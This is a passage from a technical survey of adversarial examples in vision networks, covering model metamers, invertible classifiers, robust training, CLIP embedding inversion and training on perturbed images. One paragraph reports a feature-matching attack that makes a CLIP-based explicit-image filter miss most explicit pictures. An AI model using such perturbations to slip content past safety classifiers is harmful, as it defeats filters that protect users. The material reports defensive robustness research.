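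Many units were inactive for the starting noise, so they gave the search no gradient. The same problem may also have hampered the linearised attack on Caffenet. The team worked around it by setting the gradient to 1 for every unit at the step where the matched layer cuts off negative values, so the search could activate the inactive ones.

A metamer had to pass two tests before people saw it. First, its activations had to match the photograph's better than chance on two correlation measures and a signal-to-noise ratio, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. Second, the network had to put both images in the same category. Correlations were typically close to 1, and very few images passed the first test but failed the second.

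### What people recognised

The team used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, car and oven. Participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. No participant saw both a photograph and its metamer. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people named about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

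This test is more lenient than the one in colour vision, where the two lights must look identical. Feather and colleagues chose it because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to naming an object, and most of these networks learned only to name objects. Someone who can't recognise a metamer can tell it from the photograph, so a network that fails the lenient test would also fail the strict one.

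The first experiment covered five standard ImageNet classifiers. People recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Human recognition fell with layer depth and was close to chance at the last layers, although the networks still classified the metamers as well as they did the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern.

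Five networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result, as did four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to different crops of one picture. Training on artificially restyled pictures, which makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, didn't help. The effect also appeared in two networks that recognise spoken words. People picked the word they heard from 793 options, and they did much worse with metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

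Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, ran a similar search and two simpler surveys. In one, people judged whether the matched image looked more like the photograph or the noise that the search had started from. In the other, they matched images to three candidate photographs, where guessing gives 33%. These are the results for ImageNet networks:

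| Network | Training | Judged closer to the photograph | Matched to the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Standard | 0% | 33% |
| ResNet50 | Standard | 5% | 38% |
| VGG16 | Standard | 0% | 34% |
| ResNet18 | Robust | 93% | 96% |
| ResNet50 | Robust | 99.5% | 99% |
| VGG16 | Robust | 95.5% | 92% |

These tasks may overstate how well robust training solves the problem. They are easy, since any visible trace of the photograph is enough for people to match an image to it rather than to noise. In Feather and colleagues' naming task, robust training made metamers more recognisable in every vision network they tried, but metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help in this way. In Nanda and colleagues' first survey, only 39% of the images from a robustly trained VGG16 for the small CIFAR-10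 pictures were judged closer to the photograph.

A network's robustness to adversarial attacks is a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and the recognisability of final-layer metamers correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without robust training. In a separate set of 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

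One modified version of AlexNet blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, and another begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Both resisted label and feature attacks better than the ordinary AlexNet, and about equally well, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often, mainly those from intermediate layers. So how much an unrelated photograph must change to match an image's features seems to be partly separate from how recognisable the images matched from noise are.

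### What the metamers add

Metamers show that a photograph's fibre can also contain inputs with no visible natural-image structure, at least to within the small error of the match. These inputs are off-manifold in pixel space, but their late-layer representations are almost the same as a photograph's. Images that share a representation therefore need not all be pictures of real things, as Sabour and colleagues' dog and altered car arguably are. The noise images that Salvatore and colleagues' network confidently classified as cats only had to share a label with photographs of cats, not a representation.

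Other networks usually can't recognise these images either. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the others, which generally couldn't recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across 219 layers of many networks, other networks largely recognised the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks don't, in addition to those the task requires it to ignore.

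People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can check directly because this search can't currently be run on a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that robust training and architectural changes greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, which suggests that they are not an inevitable part of recognising things.

### An exact version

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) avoided approximate matches by building a classifier that can run backwards. Their network F turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture contains, and each list comes from exactly one picture. The first 1,000 numbers, z_s, are the ImageNet class scores. The classifier doesn't use the rest, z_n. This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. The network's error rate was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet50.

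To combine two pictures A and B, Jacobsen and colleagues took the class scores of A and the ignored numbers of B, joined them and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

Running x forward through the network returns the same joined list, so x has exactly A's 1,000 class scores but looks like B. The team could combine almost any picture's content with any set of scores. They also ran the feature-adversary search on the class scores of an ordinary ResNet152 and got similar results, though the scores matched only approximately.

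These pictures match only in their class scores. The network is invertible, so no two pictures share all of its final-layer values. B's content is therefore still present in the last layer, in values that the classifier doesn't use, and someone with the whole layer could recover it. Caffenet's FC7 layer is different because its 4,096 activations are generally too few to determine a picture.

Why would a classifier ignore so much? Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a few features predict the labels well, there is little to gain from using others. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the label information in a picture splits into two parts:

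I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Here y is the label. Training increases the first term. When the class scores already determine the label, the second term is zero, but z_n may still contain the same information. On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained only on the ignored numbers did better than the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues changed the objective by adding a second classifier that predicts the label from the ignored numbers, z_n, and training the network to make that classifier fail. After this, replacing a digit's z_n changed its style but not which digit it was. They also trained networks on digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the class, then tested them on digits without that pixel. The invertible network's error rate on the test digits was 57% with the usual objective and 35% with the new one. The training objective therefore explains part of the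 excess invariance, at least for digits. They didn't report a similar repair for ImageNet photographs.

### Is the search to blame?

A photograph's fibre, the set of images that produce the same activations, contains the photograph itself and, when the search finds a noise-like metamer, noise-like images too. The search can't show how common each kind is, because it doesn't sample the fibre evenly. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, a study of human vision, notes that synthesised metamers are a small subset of all metamers and that the synthesis procedure can strongly influence which ones are found. Feather and colleagues accept that uneven sampling could distort comparisons between networks, though it can't explain why unrecognisable metamers exist.

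A linear layer shows where the bias comes from. Gradient descent changes the image only in directions that affect the representation, so it ends at the match nearest to its starting point, as in the two-pixel example used earlier to explain ImageBind. Deep networks aren't linear, but the same tendency would explain why searches find images that resemble their starting point, whether that is a car or static.

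Starting from noise can't fully explain why the matched image doesn't look like a dog, because the noise was faint. If matching the late layer had required a visible dog, the dog would have shown through the noise. An image evidently needs much less than a visible dog to match that layer's activations.

Nanda and colleagues tested how the search affects the matches by changing its penalty while keeping the network and target photograph the same. With no penalty, the matches for a standard ResNet50 looked like the starting noise. A penalty that favoured smooth, photograph-like images brought back some of the photograph's colours and patterns. They then used a penalty that favoured images unlike the photograph, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. With this penalty, even the matches for a robustly trained ResNet50 looked nothing like the target. The robust network's fibres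 therefore contain such images too, although a search without a penalty doesn't normally find them.

Feather and colleagues also tried a smoothness penalty on a standard AlexNet. It made metamers easier to recognise, but less so than robust training did, and they remained much harder to recognise than photographs. They consider penalties irrelevant to their aim, which is to find out which images produce matching activations in the network without added constraints.

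#### Matching several networks at once

If each network has its own peculiarities, an image matched on several networks should depend less on those of any single one. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers by taking ten gradient steps on one network, ten on the next, and so on, for 40,000 steps. For a group of four convolutional networks with standard training, the late-layer metamers, matched at about 80% of each network's depth, looked natural and recognisable, while those from single networks did not.

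Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 networks that were not used in the search. On average, these networks assigned the expected class to 42% of late-layer metamers, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. The study did not test people, though Feather and colleagues' results suggest that other networks are a reasonable substitute. The method also depends on the architecture. Standard vision transformers produced poor metamers even when used as a group, and robustly trained ones produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

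An image that matches all four networks also matches each one individually. The natural-looking images were therefore valid solutions for the single-network search too, at least to the accuracy of the joint match, but that search found different images.

#### Searching at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got natural-looking images from CLIP by changing how the search describes a picture. Instead of adjusting pixels one by one, they wrote the picture as a sum of layers at increasing resolutions, from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels:

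I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r))

P_r is the layer with r by r pixels, "resize" stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the result within the allowed range. The search adjusts all the layers together to increase the cosine similarity with a target embedding. Each of its 100 steps averages over 32 copies of the picture with random shifts and added noise, so patterns that raise the similarity only in one exact position have little effect.

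Summing layers lets the search make broad changes to the image with smaller steps. To brighten a block of n pixels by an amount c, an ordinary search needs n separate changes, with a total squared length of nc². A coarse layer can do the same with one change of squared length c². Since gradient descent tends to find a match that needs little total change, using layers makes it more likely to produce broad shapes than fine static. This is a rough explanation, and Fort and Whitaker say a complete theory is still missing.

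The results include recognisable volcanoes, city streets and flags, and the power spectrum falls off as 1/f², as in photographs. A natural spectrum alone would produce only cloud-like images, so the volcano's shape must come from CLIP. When the target was a photograph's embedding of just 512 numbers, the search recovered much of the photograph's layout, colours and style, but the details differed each time. Fort and Whitaker show example images but did not test whether people recognise them. They mostly used three CLIP encoders at once, but report that one is enough and that the others improve quality only slightly.

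Fort and Whitaker also compared versions of the search, using the same standard CLIP encoders throughout. Adjusting pixels directly gave noise-like patterns, and adding the random changes and extra encoders gave some structure, but only the full method produced coherent pictures. Their diagram shows that the images corresponding to one embedding include both interpretable pictures and noise-like ones. A noise-like inversion is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has learned nothing about how things look, and a coherent inversion doesn't show that the encoder would reject noise.

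Two other papers give similar evidence. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopted the multi-resolution method because images from a plain search transferred poorly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for changes that a network ignores. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than metamers. The paper describes the two kinds of image as structurally and functionally distinct, so this isn't a direct comparison of two searches for the same thing.

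### Metamers for people

Human metamers are harder to find because researchers can't compute gradients through the human visual system. They can instead generate images with a network and test whether people can tell them from the originals. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, did this with 12 people, showing them the images briefly at various distances from the centre of their vision. At every distance, participants could almost always distinguish a standard network's metamers from the original photographs. With a robustly trained network's metamers, their performance dropped to near chance far from the centre of vision, though these images still look quite different from the photographs when viewed directly.

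*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) defines metamers by people's judgments. Participants view a scene and later see a generated version of it. If they respond that the two are the same, the generated scene counts as a metamer and gives clues to what they retained from the original.

Kamao and colleagues go further and adjust the images during the experiment. They use a robustly trained ResNet50 only to choose directions in which to change a photograph, three each from an early, an intermediate and a late layer. Changes along these directions alter statistics of the layer's features across the whole picture, which are similar to a description of its texture. A participant sees the original and the altered version for 200 milliseconds each, then a copy of one of them, and reports which it matches. The program uses the answers to make the next change larger or smaller until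 it finds the point at which people begin to notice the change.

People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in late-layer ones, relative to how much those features vary among photographs. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less human-like than its late processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch in late layers, but the two results are compatible because the experiments measure opposite errors. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice but the network doesn't register, while Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that the network registers but people miss. A network could easily make both errors if its early layers record fine detail that people overlook and its late layers discard shapes that people need.

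## Representation matching in robustly trained networks

Robust training makes model metamers easier to recognise, and it also affects how a photograph looks after a search alters it to match a target photograph's representation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) ran this search on a standard network and a robustly trained one. The altered photograph could match the target's representation in the standard network and still look like the original, but it came to look like the target when the search used the robust network.

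### The same search, two kinds of training

Both networks were ResNet-50s, and the search matched representations at the layer just before the class scores. Most experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Results on full ImageNet were nearly identical.

The robust training limited the total Euclidean length of a perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the limit was 3. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by 3/√150,528, which is about 2 on the 0–255 scale. For comparison, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. The same conversion applies to other lengths:

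| Euclidean length | Even change per value, out of 255 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Limit in Engstrom and colleagues' robust training |
| 15 | 10 | Largest perturbation that a bound of δ = 10 allows |
| 30 | 20 | Limit in Gaziv and colleagues' main tests on people |
| 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two photographs |
| 388 | 255 | Distance from pure black to pure white |

Like Sabour and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues minimised the distance between the altered image's representation and the target's, but they set no effective limit on how much the image could change. Each search took 10,000 gradient steps and did not penalise unnatural images. On the robust network, the resulting images shared the target's main features, though not every detail, whichever photograph the search started from. On the standard network, they often looked more like the starting photograph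 than the target.

The team then limited the size of the perturbation. On the standard network, the search consistently got close to the target's representation without moving far from the source. On the robust network, it couldn't get close until the limit was much larger than the 3 used in training. Even under a tight limit, when the match was poor, recognisable features of the target appeared in the picture, whereas Sabour and colleagues' successful attacks on Caffenet had left no visible trace of the target.

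Searches that started from noise also produced recognisable versions of their targets on the robust network. This worked even for photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine and for structured random patterns. The network had never been given labels for these, so the layer evidently holds information about appearance beyond the nine classes. Engstrom and colleagues also blended two pictures a and b by searching for an image with the representation λR(a) + (1 − λ)R(b), where R gives the representation and λ runs from 0 to 1. The intermediate images looked plausible on the robust network, but on the standard one they looked much like two photographs laid over each other.

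Using a search with a changed penalty, Nanda and colleagues found images that looked nothing like the target but matched its representation in a robust ResNet50. Engstrom and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that two images may need similar content to have similar representations in a robust network.

### What single features look like

A related search changes an image to maximise one activation in the layer, regardless of the others. On the standard network, the resulting images looked meaningless and often resembled their starting images. On the robust network, maximising a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, including noise. The test photographs with the highest values of that activation also contained the pattern, so it was not merely an artefact of the search.

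If the search stops early, it adds a feature to a photograph without destroying the original content. Engstrom and colleagues added stripes or red limbs to pictures of various animals by stopping as soon as the chosen activation was larger than any other in the layer.

Researchers who visualise standard networks usually guide the search with random shifts or a penalty on unnatural images, so the resulting picture partly reflects these additions, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions. The search did not need them for the robust network.

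### Why a distant match needs a large change

Suppose that, between the source s and the altered image x, a pixel change of length r can move the representation by at most L·r. Let D be the distance between the representations of the source and the guide, and let q be the fraction of that distance that remains after the search. The representation must have moved by at least (1 − q)D, so

‖x − s‖ ≥ (1 − q)D / L

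Suppose that a perturbation of length 3 can move a robust network's representation by at most a tenth of D, and that the same rate holds everywhere. Then L = D/30, and a perfect match needs a perturbation of length at least 30. Closing 88% of the distance, as Sabour and colleagues did on average at FC7, needs a length of at least 26. If a perturbation of length 3 can move a standard network's representation by D, the inequality allows a perfect match with a perturbation of that length, which would be practically invisible.

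Protection depends on the ratio D/L. Halving every activation in the network would halve L, but it would also halve D, so it would give no protection.

However, robust training doesn't guarantee a small L, because the usual objective penalises wrong labels, not changes in the representation. In a ResNet-50 with nine classes, the class scores are nine weighted sums of 2,048 activations, so the representation could change in at least 2,039 independent directions without affecting any score. Engstrom and colleagues found by experiment that the representation nevertheless resisted matching.

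Training also covers only the neighbourhood of the training images. A perturbation of length 30 amounts to ten steps of length 3, and only the first starts at a photograph, so the objective doesn't directly limit what happens in the other nine. The inequality concerns only the size of the change, so a perturbation of length 30 could be a drawing of a dog or a layer of coarse static.

### Why the change looks like the target

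The search follows the gradient, so patterns in the gradient determine what the search adds to the image. A standard classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels looks like noise, while a robust classifier's tends to highlight the object. Researchers call gradients that highlight the object perceptually aligned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes them to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the network responds less to changes that move an image off the data manifold than to changes that keep it on the manifold.

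Close to a photograph x, they treat the manifold as flat. Any small change u then splits into a part along the manifold and a part u_off at right angles to it. For one of the network's outputs f, they compare the average effect of the off-manifold part with that of the whole change:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

Here E is an average over random noise that is equally strong in all directions. For very faint noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f·u, where ∇f is the gradient. The ratio then becomes ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖², the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A network is therefore insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

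For example, suppose pictures have two pixels, a and b, and natural images vary only in a. If f = 3a + 4b, the off-manifold share of the squared gradient norm is 16/25, or 64%. If training reduces the weight on b from 4 to 1, the share falls to 1/10, or 10%, and following the gradient mostly changes a, the pixel that varies in natural images.

Robust training perturbs images in every direction alike, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce this share. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell one class from another, but none away from it. They consider a penalty on the size of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

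λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

Training can shrink the second part without losing accuracy on the data, but shrinking the first eventually makes classes harder to distinguish. They argue this but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

The researchers tested the idea on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the directions along the manifold using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of the same size. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

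Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations of an AlexNet and is therefore an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

In another test, they put a letter "A", which had no bearing on the class, beside handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust network. This supports a refined version of their account, in which gradients follow only the part of the data that is relevant to the label. They note that large, varied datasets may have no irrelevant part, since even the background helps to predict the class.

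The account explains the start of a matching search better than its end. The theorem covers tiny changes to an image on the manifold, but the search takes thousands of steps and recomputes the gradient at images that may no longer be on the manifold.

### What people report seeing

Gaziv and colleagues asked whether perturbations computed on robust networks also affect people. They recruited 119 participants online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories it belonged to. Most perturbations had a length of 30 or less, and the researchers estimated that random changes in this range don't disturb human recognition.

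With a robust ResNet50 and perturbations of length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Targeted perturbations also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet (55%) and on random noise (70%), though the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations disrupted people's answers.

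One version of the experiment closely resembled feature matching. For each of nine new animal classes, the team averaged the robust network's representations of 60 pictures. They then altered other images to match one of these averages. People's answers still tended to follow the target, though less often than before.

The size of the perturbations alone can't explain these results. Perturbations of the same size computed on a standard network hardly affected people's answers. Neither did moving the picture a distance of 30, roughly a quarter of the way, towards a real photograph of the target category. The robust network must therefore be sensitive to some of the same patterns as people.

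But a perturbation of length 30 is large, ten times the limit in the network's training and about twice what a bound of δ = 10 allows. Gaziv and colleagues measured which category people chose, not whether they noticed the alteration. If the search had drawn visible dog features onto a bird, "dog" would be a reasonable answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are vulnerable to changes as faint as those in Sabour and colleagues' car. It also took about twice as strong a perturbation to change people's answers as to change those of a second robust network with the same kind of training.

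More recently, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for images on which robust networks and people might disagree, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. For each pair of four robust ImageNet classifiers, they searched for pictures that the two confidently put in different classes. They made the pictures with an image generator, so the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgments for each of the 1,008 pictures.

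Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of judgments, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because every human choice agreed with exactly one classifier in the pair. But the individual scores could have differed widely. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored about 86% to 88%. None of the four scored close to this, even on pictures that all ten participants classified alike.

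Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that hadn't been used to make the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Greater robustness to attack didn't predict better agreement. These results are compatible with Gaziv and colleagues', since a robust network can share some of people's sensitivities and still place the boundaries between categories differently. Reznik and colleagues' pictures could also lie far from any photograph, where robust training doesn't directly constrain how a network responds.

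### Robust versions of CLIP

Standard CLIP encoders have the same weakness as standard classifiers, and robust training has similar effects on them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned several encoders on ImageNet photographs with δ = 4. One of their methods, FARE, works directly on the embedding:

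minimise over the weights: the average, over images, of the largest ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + η)‖² for any allowed η

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one and η is the perturbation. This objective penalises the movement that a feature adversary needs, at least near the training images. It also keeps the embeddings close to the original ones, so CLIP's text encoder still works with them. The other method, TeCoA, uses class labels.

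To invert a photograph's embedding, the team started from a grey image with faint noise and adjusted it over 500 steps to increase the cosine similarity between its embedding and the photograph's. Standard CLIP produced only noise, while the robust versions produced pictures with the right subjects, colours and layout, including small details such as lettering, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. Different starting noise gave slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene. A robust version of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, also gave recognisable pictures, but they often had a pattern of square patches.

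Croce and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the inversions. Instead, they measured how similar the inversions of 100 photographs were to the originals according to other encoders:

| Encoder used for the inversion | Similarity in standard CLIP | Similarity in standard DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
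| Standard DINO | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.82 |

An image matched to a photograph in standard CLIP had almost the same representation as the photograph in that network, but an almost unrelated one in DINO. Matches made in the robust encoders transferred much better, which suggests that those images contained more of the photograph's content.

Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution search produced recognisable pictures from CLIP without robust training. Croce and colleagues also got interpretable pictures from standard CLIP when they used 32 randomly altered copies of the image at each step of the search, though the robust encoders' pictures had less fine-grained noise.

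They also tested feature matching on a program that classified a picture as explicit or harmless by finding its nearest neighbour among labelled images. The attack used δ = 8 to move an explicit picture's embedding towards those of 16 harmless ones. With standard CLIP, the share of explicit pictures that the program recognised fell from 91.6% to 4.2%. With the FARE encoder, it fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. When the attack moved harmless pictures towards explicit ones instead, the share of harmless pictures classified correctly with FARE fell from 88.6% to 50.6%. Small perturbations can therefore still move a robust encoder's embeddings far enough to change their nearest neighbours.

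Robust training may also help with text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that captions reconstructed from the embeddings of robust CLIP text encoders were closer to the originals on every measure, although the words were often in the wrong order.

### Accuracy and the choice of perturbation

Robust training made Engstrom and colleagues' networks less accurate on ordinary photographs:

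| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, perturbations up to length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which suggests that some of the patterns it suppresses help to predict the class. It is also a harder problem to solve, which could explain part of the drop. The size of the drop varies. The best of Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers, a much larger network, labelled 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and 62.3% under a strong attack with δ = 4.

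Robust training made CLIP better at matching human judgments of visual similarity but worse at zero-shot classification. Croce and colleagues used a test in which people had judged which of two pictures was more like a third. Standard CLIP matched their choices 87.2% of the time, the FARE version 90.6% and the TeCoA version 92.3%. But average zero-shot accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2% with FARE and to 56.2% with TeCoA.

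This makes it hard to call robust features the natural features. They are closer to what people notice, but photographs also contain predictive patterns that people don't notice. Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a way to build in a human preference, because the researcher chooses perturbations that people tolerate and trains the network to tolerate them too. Some of the resemblance to human vision therefore comes from that choice.

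In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, the size and type of perturbation limit used in training affected how much the networks could influence people's answers. Networks trained with a limit of 1 had less effect on people than those trained with a limit of 3, and raising the limit to 10 made the perturbations less efficient at disrupting people's answers. Networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel also steered people's answers much less well than those trained with a limit on the perturbation's total length.

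Harrington and Deza also tested images from a model of peripheral vision, which keeps a picture's coarse layout but scrambles its local textures. These images became harder to tell from the originals as they moved away from the centre of view, at a similar rate to the robust network's metamers. The robust network's features may therefore be more like the texture summaries that people seem to use in peripheral vision than the detail they see when they look straight at an object.

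## Training on perturbations alone

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the patterns that robust training suppresses help to predict the class. They perturbed photographs until a network put them in other classes, relabelled them with those classes and trained a new network on them. Almost every label in this training set looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many ordinary photographs correctly.

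### Patterns that predict but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function f that turns an image x into a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or respond to a faint texture that nobody notices. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and features that average zero over the data, their definitions come to this:

- A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over ordinary images.
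- A useful feature is robust if y·f(x + η) is still positive on average when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation η for each image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones. Any non-robust feature the network uses makes it more accurate on ordinary images, but an attacker can also reverse that feature.

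### Mislabelled images that teach the right classes

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images with correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

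In the random-target version, step 2 picks the target by chance. In the fixed-target version, each original class always has the same target, so that every cat, for example, becomes a "deer". The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly, either limit changes each pixel value by about 2 out of 255. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

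| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

On a separately collected set of CIFAR-type test images, the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target one 44%.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Both results make sense if networks trained on the same kind of data use many of the same non-robust features.

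### Why the fixed targets matter

Suppose that a network distinguishes cats from dogs by two features. One, r, depends on the visible shape of the face and equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The other, n, depends on a faint texture and equals 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can reverse n but not r:

| Original image | Target and new label | r after the attack | n after the attack |
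|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cat | Cat | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.2 | −0.3 |

The fixed-target set contains only the top two rows, where either feature predicts the new labels perfectly. A network that relies on r learns to call cat faces dogs and gets every ordinary image wrong, while one that relies on n gets them all right. Good accuracy on ordinary images must therefore come from the non-robust feature, n.

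With random targets, all four rows are equally common, and r averages 0.2 for images labelled "cat" and −0.2 for those labelled "dog". The attack has made the visible feature weakly predictive of the new labels, so a network could learn the true classes partly from that feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, and more complex robust features could leak more. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

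Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often the fixed-target network gave the answer it would have learned from the visible content, such as "deer" for a cat, since cats were labelled "deer" in training. It gave that answer for 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the correct answer for 43.7%. When they computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the figures were 65.5% and 5.8%. Perturbations this small rarely change a robust network's answer, so they add little that the new network could learn from instead of the visible content.

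*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variation in which the training set contained no cat images. The network still recognised ordinary cats, evidently because it had learned from images of other things that the attack had perturbed towards "cat". The cat images had been perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog", so removing them left that label without examples. The network then tended to classify ordinary frogs as trucks, because the perturbed frog images were labelled "truck". It could therefore also learn from the visible content, at least when no training images were perturbed towards the correct class.

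These results suggest that when a network classifies a perturbed car as a dog, it may be detecting a pattern that occurs in real photographs of dogs and helps to identify them, although people don't use it. The wrong label doesn't necessarily mean that the network failed to detect something in the image. Ilyas and colleagues add that penalties which make visualisations look meaningful to people can hide the patterns that a standard network relies on.

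### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Not all adversarial examples contain such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that fool one network and almost no other. The search minimises

E(f, x, target class) + average over i of E(fᵢ, x, true class)

where E is a network's error on the given class, f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The perturbation must fool f while leaving the other ten correct, which should discourage it from using patterns that all of them recognise.

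Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack. The table gives the share of images that sent a freshly trained network to the target class, followed by the results of training on the relabelled images:

| Attack | Fools a fresh network | Correct answer after training | Shifted answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, δ = 8 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
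| Nakkiran's, δ = 8 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

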